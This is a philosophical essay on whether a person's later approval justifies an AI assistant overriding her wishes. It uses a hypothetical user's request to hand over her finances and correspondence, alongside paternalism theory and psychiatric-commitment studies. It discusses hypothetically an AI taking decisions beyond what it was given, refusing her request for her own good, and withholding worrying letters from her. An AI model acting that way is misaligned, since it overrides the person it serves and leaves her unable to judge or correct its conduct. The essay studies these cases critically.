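# Does later endorsement show that an AI should have taken over someone's decisions?

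## What is being tested when an AI is asked to take over someone's decisions?

An AI assistant can pay bills, send job applications and answer letters, and people sometimes ask it to make the decisions behind those tasks too. One way to judge whether it should agree is the *endorsement test*, under which an act towards a person is right, or probably right, if that person will later endorse it. Parents appeal to this test when they tell a child "you'll thank me one day", and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this reasoning is sound.

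In a hypothetical case, Mara, a competent adult who is tired of running her own affairs, asks her AI assistant to take over her money, job search and correspondence permanently. It would decide what she spends, which jobs she applies for and accepts, and what she writes to whom. She does not say what should happen if she changes her mind. Mara is the AI's *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Her request that it make decisions she would otherwise make is a *delegation request*. If the AI takes over those decisions, that is a *handover*, whether or not she asked for it.

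Leaving aside compromises such as a trial month, the AI can agree, decline because it thinks Mara would be worse off, or go further than she asked and also start choosing her doctors and her next flat, on the grounds that these affect her finances. Declining for her own good and taking more than she offered are both *overrides*, meaning that the AI acts against what she asked for. Some years later, Mara is either glad or sorry about the AI's choice.

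| What the AI does | Mara is later glad | Mara is later sorry |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and takes over what she asked | Her request seems sound, and the AI seems right to have granted it | The AI seems too compliant, though she did ask for this |
| Declines, for her own good | The AI seems to have seen something she missed | The AI seems to have refused her a choice that was hers |
| Takes over more than she asked | The AI seems to have known her needs better than she did | The AI had neither her permission nor, as it turns out, her approval |

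Someone who applies the endorsement test looks only at the columns, judging the AI right if Mara is glad and wrong if she is sorry. The rows also matter, because a bad result that Mara asked for gives her a different complaint from one the AI imposed on her. Mara also experiences only one row. If the AI agrees and she is glad, she has not learned how she would have felt had it declined, and the case for agreeing depends on that comparison.

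### What "she endorsed it later" can mean

*Retrospective endorsement* is a person's approval, after the fact, of what someone did to or for them. The term covers several attitudes that can occur separately, but the literature has conflated them from the start. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager on the child's later recognition that they were wise. Within a few lines he wrote of two different attitudes, the child seeing that the parent was correct and the child coming to welcome what the parent did. He used the term *future-oriented consent* for relying on what a person will come to welcome rather than on what they welcome now. Critics took him to be talking about gratitude, but Chwang (2009) points out in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that Dworkin never used that word.

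Suppose the AI moved Mara to a new flat without asking. Looking back, she could hold any of these attitudes:

- Gratitude. She thanks the AI for a benefit, which implies that in hindsight she wanted it to act.
- Gladness about the outcome. She likes the flat. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river when, unknown to both of them, a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still demand payment for the soaked belongings.
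- A belief that the act was needed. Her old building was unsafe and she would never have moved on her own. She can believe this and resent the AI all the same.
- Consent. She gives the AI, late, the permission it lacked. This is *subsequent consent*, and it need not involve gratitude or even desire. People consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing they were at their own.
- Not minding. She would have preferred to stay put, but she holds nothing against the AI.

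Chwang thinks that consenting, before or after the fact, is essentially not minding, in the sense that the person gives up any claim to compensation. In the paper's example, a graduate student cited Chwang's unpublished draft and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for the citation but did not mind it. Other philosophers require more of consent, such as an outward sign given in time to make a difference, so it is safer to treat consenting and not minding as separate attitudes.

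*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) distinguishes being glad of a choice from being glad that somebody steered you into it. People who want to direct their own lives, mistakes included, can be pleased with where they ended up but unhappy about how they got there. So asking Mara "are you happy with how things are now?" would show what she thinks of the flat, but not what she thinks of the AI.

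### When helping Mara is paternalism

*Paternalism* means overriding or interfering with a person's choice for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, also by Gerald Dworkin, gives three conditions: one party does or omits something that interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it expects the other to be better off.

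If the AI simply agrees, it has Mara's consent and the label does not apply. If it takes over her medical choices for her own good, the label clearly applies, even if she never notices, because the definition requires only that she has not consented.

An AI's refusal to take over is harder to classify as paternalism. Dworkin's 1972 essay dealt with coercion and set aside cases such as giving poor people goods instead of cash, where someone withholds a thing for the recipient's good without restricting what the recipient may do. By that standard, an AI that refuses Mara's request does not interfere with her, because she keeps every decision she had. The later definition includes omissions, and Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes a refusal that clearly qualifies. Mr. R., paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident, has full decisional capacity and asks his doctors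 to disconnect his ventilator. An intern wants to refuse because Mr. R. had told his wife two years earlier that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition.

Like Mr. R., Mara is a competent adult whose request about her own life is refused for her own good. But the refusal keeps Mr. R. on a machine he wants removed from his body, while Mara remains in charge of her bank account. Whether the AI interferes with her autonomy probably depends on whether she had a claim to its service. The encyclopedia's nearest comparison is a father who distrusts a child's financial sense and leaves the money to a sibling to manage. Since the child had no legal claim to the inheritance, it is doubtful that the father interfered with anything. An assistant that Mara pays to act on her instructions owes her more than the father owed the child. An AI is not being paternalistic, however, if it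 declines because it doubts its own competence or because its errors would hurt her creditors.

Two standard distinctions help identify the kind of paternalism involved. A *soft* paternalist interferes only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts, so an AI that made sure Mara understood her request and then complied would be a soft paternalist at most. A *hard* paternalist may refuse her request even if she understands it and is acting voluntarily. A *weak* paternalist corrects only the means people choose to reach their own ends, and could object to the handover because Mara wants more free time and it would not give her any. A *strong* paternalist will also overrule the ends themselves.

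Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, lists three common objections to strong and hard paternalism: it is arrogant to claim to know people's values better than they do, choosing for oneself is part of living well, and overruling a competent adult is disrespectful. Davies finds these objections broadly persuasive but argues that they weaken when the person's values are going to change a great deal, as with a young person who cares only about youth and makes choices that lead to a miserable old age. On this argument, the later Mara's view might count against the view of the Mara who is asking.

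Her words "for good" add another complication. John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all paternalism towards adults, but he made an exception for a person who sells himself into slavery, because the seller gives up all later use of the liberty that would justify respecting the sale. Dworkin thinks part of this reasoning fails, since the seller might be right about his own interests. He keeps a narrower principle that interference is acceptable when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person interfered with. Mara is not selling herself, and the principle would hardly apply if the AI returned her decisions whenever she asked, but it would clearly apply if the AI refused to return them.

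### Three jobs later approval might do

Suppose Mara will approve, in one of the senses above. People who appeal to such approval seldom say how it is supposed to support their case.

Later endorsement might make the act right. Chwang defends a version of this view for subsequent consent. Everyone accepts that prior consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. If it does so because the person doesn't mind the act, then not minding it afterwards should also make it permissible. In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) rejects this conclusion. A patient agrees to have a broken nose repaired but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, an excellent judge of what patients end up liking, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves the nose. Sun holds that the surgeon has seriously wronged the patient. Sun reaches the same verdict about a real case, in which a woman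 named Jessica told her boyfriend to push her off a canyon swing if she could not jump, then changed her mind at the edge and begged him not to. He pushed her anyway, and she was glad afterwards.

Sun writes about consent to what others do to our bodies and allows that consent over property may work differently, so the argument does not fully apply to Mara's savings. Still, the surgeon's case is uncomfortably similar to that of an AI that takes over more than she asked it to. Subsequent consent is appealing partly because it covers situations where nobody can ask first, such as research on unconscious emergency patients. But an AI that already handles Mara's correspondence can ask her in one message before it acts.

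Timing is also a problem, because the AI has to act before any approval exists. Chwang answers that if we judge acts by what the agent could reasonably expect, a justified expectation of consent is enough to authorise the act. Similarly, a surgeon who reasonably believes a patient has agreed is not to blame if someone forged the consent form. This solves the timing problem, but the AI's authority then depends entirely on how well it can predict Mara's approval.

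Later approval might instead be *evidence* that the act was right. In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) takes roughly this view of nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented, without removing any option. He treats welfare as the aim and people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of it. On this view, the handover was good or bad for Mara whatever she later thought of it, and her verdict is a more or less reliable sign of which.

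Approval might instead be a minimum condition, which an act must meet but which is not enough to justify it. Dworkin called the child's eventual recognition a "moral limitation" on parental power. This suggests that parents who do not expect that recognition should hold back, but it leaves open what else they need. Sunstein ends up using the standard in a similar way for the hard cases, to exclude some options without selecting one. In one of his examples, an employer rearranges the cafeteria so that Gretchen, who liked her high-calorie lunches, now eats salad and likes that. Had she disliked the salad, the change would have failed the standard. Even a minimum condition needs a rule about which approvals count. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) criticizes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for making concessions to paternalism that people come to endorse and then putting arbitrary limits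 on the endorsement.

### The act can cause the approval

Whichever job it has, Mara's approval faces the same difficulty: the act she is judging may have produced the approval she judges it with.

In a *self-validating choice*, the person would approve afterwards of whichever option was taken. Sunstein gives the example of Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with thin coverage. She prefers it and has no interest in switching, but if her employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have preferred that one. Another example is Thomas, a patient who is unsure about an operation and follows his doctor's advice to have it. He would have followed advice against it just as contentedly. Whichever way they go, Sunstein writes, "they will agree that they are better off." Mary and Thomas had no settled preference to begin with, but an intervention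 can also change an existing preference. Jonathan liked talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings put him off, and now he cannot imagine why anyone does it.

For approval as evidence, the damage is easy to calculate. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the act was good, given that she is glad = prior odds × P(glad if it was good) / P(glad if it was bad).

Suppose Mara's handover is equally likely to have been good or bad. If she would be glad nine times in ten after a good handover and three times in ten after a bad one, her gladness raises the probability that hers was good from 50% to 75%. If she would be glad nine times in ten either way, the probability stays at 50%. Treating approval as a minimum condition has the same problem, because a condition that nearly every act meets rules out almost nothing. And if approval makes acts right, an AI able to shape Mara's attitudes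 could make its own acts right by getting her to approve of them.

A handover like Mara's can itself lead her to approve of it in several ways. She may stop wanting what she no longer has, which philosophers call an *adaptive preference*. The handover may be a *transformative experience*, one that teaches her what she could not have known beforehand and changes what she values. The AI may also influence her judgment, because it now handles her letters, accounts and job offers, and much of what she knows about how the handover is going reaches her through it. If the AI declines instead, Mara has to keep managing her money, and she may come to approve of the refusal because she has become proud of managing it.

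An approval can have a cause without being suspect. Parents instil the values by which their grown children later judge them, and few people call that cheating. Chwang suggests looking at how the approval was produced. Brainwashing disqualifies consent because it bypasses the person's reasoning, whereas a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge still makes up his own mind about the intervention. Chwang deliberately leaves the line between acceptable and unacceptable causes vague. Ben-Moshe draws a related line between standards a person could come to accept by deliberating from her current values and those she could reach only through a nonrational conversion, such as a blow to the head. Having an AI decide things for years would fall somewhere between deliberation and a blow to the head, but neither Chwang nor Ben-Moshe specifies where.

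Pettigrew does not think it is enough to ask Mara beforehand as well as afterwards. Asking her beforehand solves the problem when the AI takes over more than she asked, assuming she would have said no, but not in the row where the AI agrees, because there she has already said yes.

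## Can later thanks justify overriding what a person asked for?

The *thank-you theory* is the view that an override is justified if the person will later be grateful for it or approve of it. It developed in the 1970s in discussions of children and people with serious mental illness, whose refusals others already felt entitled to ignore. One philosopher then tried to extend it to competent adults like Mara. If an AI took over more of her decisions than she offered, or turned down her offer for her own good, the natural defence would be that she will thank it one day.

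### From children and patients to everyone

Gerald Dworkin appealed to the consent a person will give later only to justify what parents do, because a child cannot yet reason as an adult does. Some earlier philosophers had extended this reasoning to adults, arguing that they are irrational too, so coercing them only makes them do what they would do if they were fully rational and doesn't really go against their will. Dworkin thought this disguised the interference. For adults he relied instead on consent given beforehand, as when Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says once he hears the Sirens. He also relied on what fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own worst decisions, mainly those that are far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse.

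One of Dworkin's examples about adults does appeal to later opinion. A driver knows the risks but won't wear a seat belt because he finds fastening it such a nuisance. Dworkin thinks the driver has weighed things wrongly, partly because after a serious crash he would admit that the nuisance wasn't so bad. But Dworkin adds that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values than when it is about facts. If an AI turned Mara down, she and the AI might well agree on the facts but disagree about how much running her own life is worth.

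The psychiatrist Alan Stone named the theory in his book *Mental Health and Law* (1975). American courts were then making it harder to commit people to hospital against their will. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court ruled that before committing someone, Wisconsin had to prove an extreme likelihood that they would immediately harm themselves or others. Stone (1981), in *Developments in Law and Psychiatry*, complained that this approach neglected the needs of psychotic patients, the vast majority of whom are not dangerous. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and commit people when treatment would benefit them. According to Peele (1976), in a review also titled *Mental Health and Law*, Stone's test was whether former patients, once rational again, would say thank you for their confinement and treatment.

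Another reviewer, Robitscher, quotes a version of the test that doesn't mention thanks. The question in that version is whether a reasonable man with the patient's illness and suffering would give up a certain amount of freedom, in that particular institution, for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. *An empirical comparison of the Stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* applied both standards to 503 patients. Only 35 met Stone's, and Massachusetts law already allowed the commitment of 32 of those. So the theory, with its conditions, was stricter than the law then in force. (Researchers have separately used surveys to study whether committed patients do come to give thanks.) Mara is competent, so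 Stone's version does not allow an AI to override her, however grateful she might later be.

Competence is not a fixed requirement in the first general defence of the theory. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, looked for the conditions under which people may coercively interfere with someone for that person's own welfare. Such an act seems to violate a right to non-interference, and consent is a way of giving up that right. Carter therefore built a necessary and sufficient condition on the person's actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the forms the consent can take:

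- The person explicitly consents before the interference.
- The person explicitly consents after it.
- The person is disposed, afterwards, to consent if somebody asks, or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

The last form covers people who never find out. Suppose the AI quietly moves Mara's savings to another bank and she doesn't notice. On Carter's account, the AI can still have her consent if she would say "fine" when told, or would say it once she learned that the old bank was about to fail. This resembles hypothetical consent, which Enoch (2017) discusses in *Hypothetical Consent* using an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed to life-saving treatment if awake. The difference is that anyone can check Mara's disposition by telling her about the bank, while the patient can't be woken and asked. The weak point in Carter's account is the "relevant piece of information".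 For almost any override, some fact would persuade the person to accept it, and an AI that handles Mara's correspondence also influences which facts she sees. The clause would be much safer if the AI had to tell her everything relevant and then ask.

The theory appeals partly because consent is more respectable than paternalism. Chwang's doctoral dissertation, *The Duty Against Paternalism*, held that respecting people's freedom means intervening in their lives only with their consent. Somebody who believes this can still approve of some rescues if later consent counts. But Pope (2005) argues in *Monstrous Impersonation* that most consent-based defences of hard paternalism are either incoherent or carry no moral weight, and that the few exceptions still rest on the good that the interference does. Pope would rather have policymakers weigh that good openly against the lost liberty.

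### Can permission arrive after the act?

Van De Veer objected that people keep a right until they give it up. If Mara still had her right when the AI interfered, the AI violated it. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" how giving the right up later could change that, and he wondered whether the theory needed a cause to come after its effect.

Chwang answers that if consent just means not minding, then consenting only gives up a claim to compensation, which a person can also do afterwards. A present power can also depend on a future event, as when a borrower can get a loan today because of a repayment that comes later.

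A person who is later glad of an act does not thereby give up any claim against whoever did it. In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak imagines a man whose wife breaks his heart by leaving him for someone else. He then marries a woman he loves more, and comes to think that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation, his first wife cannot argue that he has now consented because he is glad she left.

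Separating consent from gratitude makes later consent coherent, but it gives up much of the thank-you theory. Predicting that Mara will be glad is no longer enough, because she can be glad and still mind. The AI has to predict that she will let the matter drop, and people do that for many reasons, including tiredness. Sun varies the cosmetic surgery case so that the patient wakes up upset, though not upset enough to press charges, and after a few years no longer minds. Chwang's view implies that the surgeon did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, because a person who gives up a claim to compensation seems to have had one. Chwang suggests that later consent may be the same as forgiveness, but forgiving someone implies that they did something wrong.

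The timing also matters for a practical reason. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, draws on Tziporah Kasachkoff and other critics of the theory to argue that consent exists partly so that people can control what others do to them. A right would offer little protection if everyone had to wait to see whether its holder later approved. In Kasachkoff's example, a theft does not become borrowing even if the owner comes to approve of it.

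Chwang could reply that nobody has to wait for consent, because a justified expectation of it is enough. But an AI that acts on expected consent makes the decision for Mara, possibly after she has said no, whereas consent beforehand leaves the decision with her. The comparison with a loan overlooks this difference, because a bank risks its own money when it judges a borrower, while the AI would be risking Mara's.

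### Death and changes of mind

The expected consent may also never come. Van De Veer pointed out that the person might first be killed by lightning or a car, which would make the rightness of the interference a matter of luck. Chwang's general strategy is to show that each objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent, and it works here. If rightness depends on what actually happens, luck can also undermine prior consent, since a surgeon may be deceived about what the patient said. If it depends on what the agent could reasonably expect, luck doesn't undermine either kind of consent.

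Chwang responds in the same way to the worry that people remember the past too favourably, since they also anticipate the future too favourably. Chwang grants that later consent may in practice be more uncertain than prior consent, but treats this as a reason to rely on later consent less often rather than to reject it in principle. For an AI that may override many people, this practical uncertainty matters more than the question of principle. If it overrides people whenever it predicts later consent, and nine in ten of these predictions are correct, one in ten of the people it overrides will never have consented.

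Husak's objection is more fundamental because it does not depend on uncertainty about whether the person will later approve. Four-year-old Billy's father withholds his ice cream until he eats his vegetables. Billy might die before he is old enough to have an opinion, or grow up too stubborn to see the point. Husak thinks the father is justified even if he knew in advance that Billy would never approve. The interference is small, health is clearly valuable, the method is likely to work, four-year-olds are poorly equipped to decide such things, and a father is the right person to step in.

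The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* takes a similar view of Mill's example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. If the person condemns the rescue afterwards, it would be wrong to rescue him again, but the first rescue was still justified as long as nobody knew he would object. Chwang thinks expected consent explains the bridge case rather well, and perhaps it does. It works much less well when Billy's father can foresee his stubbornness. If the father is right to withhold the ice cream even then, later consent is not necessary, and Carter's condition is too strong.

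Kasachkoff raised a different problem. A person may come to be grateful for an override and then, after her values change again, regret it. Kasachkoff asks whether there is any limit to how many such changes can affect the judgment of what somebody did to her years before. Chwang replies that people also waver before an act, and that following whatever they said last doesn't solve the problem, since a man who refused yesterday when sober may agree today when drunk. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg would follow the person's most voluntary decision. Chwang doubts that this always works either, and imagines a creature that is muddled all its life except for five lucid minutes. It has always liked its red hat, but in those minutes it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. Chwang has no firm view about whether others should follow that order.

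So the puzzle does arise for prior consent. But a person can waver before an act only until it happens, whereas they can waver about it afterwards for the rest of their life. Chwang notes that a defender of later consent could use the person's view at the first possible moment after the act. This can work for a bridge rescue, but a permanent handover never ends, so no moment comes after it, and Mara's opinion on the first morning would be nearly worthless.

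Husak examines a real arrangement that resembles hers. Most American states that allow gambling let people ban themselves from casinos. In New Jersey a person can choose a year, five years or life, and cannot cancel the ban during that period. Suppose Smith signed up for life and years later tells the manager that he has overcome his problem and wants to place a modest bet. Feinberg would hold him to his earlier choice if he had voluntarily given up the right to revoke it. Husak thinks the manager should not automatically follow either the earlier Smith or the later one. People predict their own future wishes badly. Young adults often say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but want to go on living when they have one. Smith may also never have had a gambling problem, and may have signed up to keep a wife who has since left him.

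Mara asked the AI to take over her decisions permanently, but unlike Smith, she never agreed that it could ignore her if she changed her mind. So even Feinberg's rule would not justify the AI in refusing to return control when she asks.

Husak also thinks the manager should treat Smith the same as Jones, a gambler with the same problem who never signed anything. By the same reasoning, Odysseus's crew would have been right to ignore the orders he gave while maddened by the song, even if he had not told them to beforehand. This is awkward for Chwang, who argues that either prior and later consent both count or neither does. Husak in effect accepts this, at least for paternalism, and concludes that both are irrelevant.

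Husak calls this conclusion tentative, however, and suspects that Smith's signature might matter in one respect, by making the casino an appropriate party to step in. If that is right, Mara's request gives the AI some standing to act on her money, job search and letters, but none over her doctors.

### Don Juan

The most uncomfortable objection concerns rape. Suppose Don Juan has good reason to believe that women who refuse him always change their attitude afterwards. If expecting someone to consent later made an act permissible, he would be allowed to ignore their refusals.

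Chwang first responds that people tend to imagine the women welcoming the encounter in retrospect, which is not the same as consenting to it. If a woman never welcomed or desired it, even afterwards, but does not mind, Chwang writes that "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". Few readers will accept that conclusion, and it is a stronger reason to reject the theory than to excuse Don Juan.

The second response is more convincing. Chwang suggests that sex has special rules, under which a refusal typically outweighs consent given at another time. If a woman agreed to sex yesterday and refuses now, going ahead is rape, but nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless in general. Chwang contrasts this with an agreement to sell a collection of Beatles albums for $50. A seller who changes his mind the next day should perhaps be able to back out, but his change of mind deserves less protection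 than a refusal of sex.

This reply preserves later consent in principle by limiting where it applies, and the limits could be tight. An override often goes against a refusal, so the theory is useful only where later consent can outweigh a refusal. Sun's cosmetic surgery case suggests that it can't for most serious interventions on a person's body, sexual or otherwise. If the AI chose Mara's doctors against her wishes, that would be close to such an intervention. Moving her savings is more like the albums case, though much more than $50 is at stake, and choosing where she lives seems to fall in between.

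### When the override produces the approval

If later consent makes acts permissible, a scientist could apparently do anything to anyone and then brainwash them into consenting. Chwang first answers that this is another change of mind, and that the opinion from before the brainwashing counts for more. But this answer does not cover people who had no earlier opinion. Children raised in a cult, for example, may grow up to approve of their parents' restrictions without ever having had a chance to dissent. For them, Chwang relies on the rule that approval doesn't count if it bypassed the person's reasoning, and leaves the rest to other consent theorists.

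Chwang is right that prior consent has the same problem, since a brainwashed person's consent is void whether she gives it before or after the act. But the problem is much worse for later consent, because the act may have shaped the person who judges it. Pulling a man off a bridge takes a few seconds and doesn't change his values, while a handover may last for decades and could change the person's values in that time. The part of the theory that Chwang leaves unspecified therefore matters most for Mara.

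Ronald Dworkin, who was asking what makes someone's life go better, thought that nobody can improve a person's life by imposing on it something the person does not endorse. He added that the endorsement does not count if the methods used to secure the change weakened the person's ability to reflect on whether it was a good one. For example, threats of criminal punishment can produce sincere converts, but he did not think that such conversions show that the threats improved anyone's life.

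Ronald Dworkin's condition is useful because it can be applied while a handover is still going on. If the AI sends Mara a plain monthly account of what it decided, what it turned down and where it went wrong, she can still judge the arrangement, and may even judge it better because she has more time to think. But if it withholds worrying letters and after five years she no longer knows what she earns, her thanks shouldn't count under the condition, though they may be sincere.

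The condition is harder to apply if the AI hides nothing, but Mara stops reading the accounts and slowly loses the knowledge she would need to assess them. On a narrow reading the condition holds, because nobody used a method to win her over, but on a broad reading it fails, because the handover itself has weakened her ability to reflect on it. The broad reading seems safer, since her approval is equally uninformative whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

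Even approval that passes this test is not enough to justify the act. In Sun's example, a patient wakes up and loves his new nose. He can reflect on it perfectly well, but the surgeon still wronged him. Elizabeth Harman and Dana Howard also question whether correctly predicting that someone will be glad is a reason to act at all.

### Does declining need the same defence?

The objections so far concern an AI that takes more than Mara offered. Declining her request for her own good is also an override, but Carter and Van De Veer were both writing about coercion. Carter mentions but sets aside a broader definition by David Donaldson, under which an act is also paternalistic if the giver had an alternative that the recipient would have preferred and that would have affected the giver equally. An example is giving someone food vouchers instead of money. If running Mara's affairs would put no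 extra burden on the AI, declining for her own good is paternalistic in this sense.

Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism, published in 2000, helps explain why someone might want a definition that broad. Shiffrin holds that people can be paternalistic by omission. On her account, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for another's, on a matter that is properly the other's to control, because they think their own judgment is better. An AI that declines to take over Mara's decisions because it thinks she is wrong about what is good for her seems to do this. One could object that Mara controls whether to offer her decisions, while the AI controls whether to accept them. That objection would be good if the AI declined for reasons of its own, such as doubts about its competence, but it is weaker when the AI's only reason is a view about how Mara should live.

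In a case from *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll 2018), Fatima loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings that she may lose her hearing. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she misses a concert, which Groll calls a paradigm of paternalism. Suppose instead that Fatima has no car and asks Rob for a lift, and he refuses because of her hearing. He still puts his judgment about her ears above hers, and she may find that just as insulting. But she has no right to a lift, he has not touched anything of hers, and she can take the bus. Without coercion, Rob needs much less justification for refusing than for hiding her keys, though he still needs some.

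Sun's account of consent supports the same asymmetry. Touching someone without consent is generally wrong, but failing to touch someone who has consented is not wrong in the same way, because consent gives permission and does not by itself create a duty. Mara's request likewise permits the AI to take over, but a duty to do so would require something more, such as a contract or a promise.

This also limits what her later thanks could add. On Chwang's account, later consent works by giving up a claim. If Mara had no claim to the AI's help, she has nothing to give up, and the refusal was permissible whether or not she later likes it. If she had paid for the help, she would have a claim, which she could give up by deciding not to ask for a refund. The thank-you theory therefore matters most where the AI owed her the service, and even there her thanks would show only that she has dropped the complaint.

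How much justification a refusal needs depends a lot on Mara's alternatives. Husak thinks that automatic enrolment in a company health plan hardly interferes with anyone if opting out takes only a signature, but that it starts to look like interference if opting out takes a lot of paperwork. Mara loses an afternoon if she can find another assistant by the evening. But if every assistant declines under the same policy, she cannot delegate these decisions to an AI at all, and the refusals together work much like a ban. Whoever sets such a policy would need a justification closer to the one Gerald Dworkin demanded for paternalistic laws. He put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to use the least restrictive alternative, even if it was expensive.

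An outright refusal will often fail that last requirement. Dworkin thought rational people might accept an enforced waiting period before an irreversible decision such as suicide. Husak mentions an American rule that gives buyers three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. If the word "permanently" is a concern, an AI could ask Mara to confirm her request in a month, or agree on the condition that she can take her decisions back at any time.

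## Do people who were overridden come to approve of it?

Stone proposed the thank-you theory for psychiatric patients, and researchers have mostly tested it on them. A hospital can ask a patient on arrival whether she needs to be there, treat her regardless of her answer, and ask again after she goes home. If Stone was right, many patients who first said no should later say yes, and some should be grateful.

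Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, ran this test at one hospital in Pennsylvania and one in Virginia. They interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of admission. They interviewed about 62% again a few weeks after discharge, when the patients were under no legal pressure to accept treatment. Of the 64 who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed to be there later said they had not.

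The 52% figure overestimates how often overridden people change their minds, because it includes voluntary patients. About four in ten of the patients who denied needing hospital had gone in voluntarily anyway, and they changed their minds more often than the involuntary patients. Among the involuntary patients who had denied the need, 61% still denied it at follow-up.

There was less evidence of gratitude. At both interviews the researchers asked patients how much choice they had felt they had, how fairly they had been treated and how they felt about the admission. Their answers hardly changed, though at the second interview they reported feeling slightly more coerced and less fairly treated. A patient could conclude that she had needed the hospital and still resent how she got there. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds about needing it (20 of 45 did,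 compared with 13 of the 18 who had not felt coerced).

Other studies also find that people can think an override was needed without being glad of it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed admission, but somewhat more than a third were pleased about it. Many of the patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* later acknowledged that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, mainly because it improved their nutrition, but their overall view of it stayed negative.

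### How much of the change is real?

Some of the apparent change of mind could come from how researchers chose and followed their patients. In a 1983 study that Gardner and colleagues describe, Kane and others interviewed 75 involuntary patients, picked out 35 who strongly objected to some part of their commitment, and interviewed those 35 again before discharge. Their answers had become more favourable. But people's answers vary from day to day, and anyone who selects the most extreme ones will usually get milder ones next time. This is *regression to the mean*. If the average answer and the spread of answers stay the same,

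expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of answers. Suppose the average is 5 out of 10 and r is 0.5. Patients who first answered 1 will then average 3 the second time, even if nobody's settled opinion has changed.

Gardner and colleagues could partly check for this because they also followed the patients who had agreed that they needed hospital. If answers had only varied randomly around fixed opinions, about as many people should have switched each way. Instead, 33 switched towards thinking they had needed hospital and 9 switched away. As a rough correction, one could treat all 9 as noise and subtract 9 from the 33. That leaves 24 real changes among the 64 who had denied the need, or 38%.

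Gardner and colleagues also considered whether recovered patients had changed their view simply because they were in a better mood. A better mood should have made them remember the whole admission more favorably, but they changed their minds only about whether they had needed it. Some patients may also have been unsure from the start but unwilling to say so while others were pressing them to enter the hospital. The researchers found this plausible but had no clear evidence for it.

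A bigger problem is that researchers fail to reach some patients a second time. In a 1988 study by Beck and Golowka, 60 of 104 patients gave a second interview, and those who had done well were more likely to give one. The patients whom Gardner and colleagues did not interview again resembled the others in age, diagnosis and their first answer about whether they needed hospital care. That is reassuring, but their later views are unknown.

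In the largest English study, dropout makes the approval rate uncertain. Researchers identified 1,570 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals, of whom 778 agreed to an interview and 396 gave another a year later. Of those 396, 40% (about 158 people) called their admission justified, meaning that they rated it above the midpoint on a scale from "entirely wrong" to "entirely right". The figure for all 778 could be anywhere from 20%, if everyone who dropped out after the first interview disapproved, to 69%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, and the researchers thought the real figure might be below 40%.

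Some of those 158 had probably never objected. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. It also reports that, among 59 of the English patients, about a quarter had thought when they were admitted that their admission was necessary. If a quarter of all 396 thought so, and none of that quarter changed their minds, only about one in five of the patients who had objected came to approve.

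### Approval varies by place and time

The same research group asked involuntary patients in 11 European countries whether they now found their admission right or wrong. Overall, 55% called it right after one month and 63% after three. At three months the figure ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one. The sites still differed after the researchers allowed for diagnosis, symptoms and other patient characteristics.

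The law may explain part of this. Of seven legal protections for patients, Germany had all seven and fairly high approval, while England had one and fairly low approval. But Sweden had five and the lowest approval at three months. The researchers studied only one to five hospitals in each country, so the differences may also reflect local staff or how people in different countries use rating scales.

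Approval does not necessarily grow with time. In England it was about 45% at one month, about half at three months and 40% at a year, though the group interviewed was not exactly the same each time. This gives some support to Kasachkoff's worry about repeated changes of mind, since the theory would look better or worse depending on when people were asked.

It is also hard to predict who will approve. People living alone were more likely than others to approve in the English study, but less likely in the European one. Symptom severity at admission did not predict approval in either study. This is a difficulty for Chwang's defence of acting on expected consent, which requires a reason to expect that the particular person will consent.

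A better predictor in England was how satisfied patients were with their treatment in the first week. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10 raised the odds of later approval by about 27%. The way staff treat patients may therefore affect what patients later think of the override, although those who were always going to approve may also have been easier to satisfy. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which drew on data from ten European countries, found that 58% of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission at three months, compared with 65% of the rest. Seclusion and physical restraint had no clear effect on approval.

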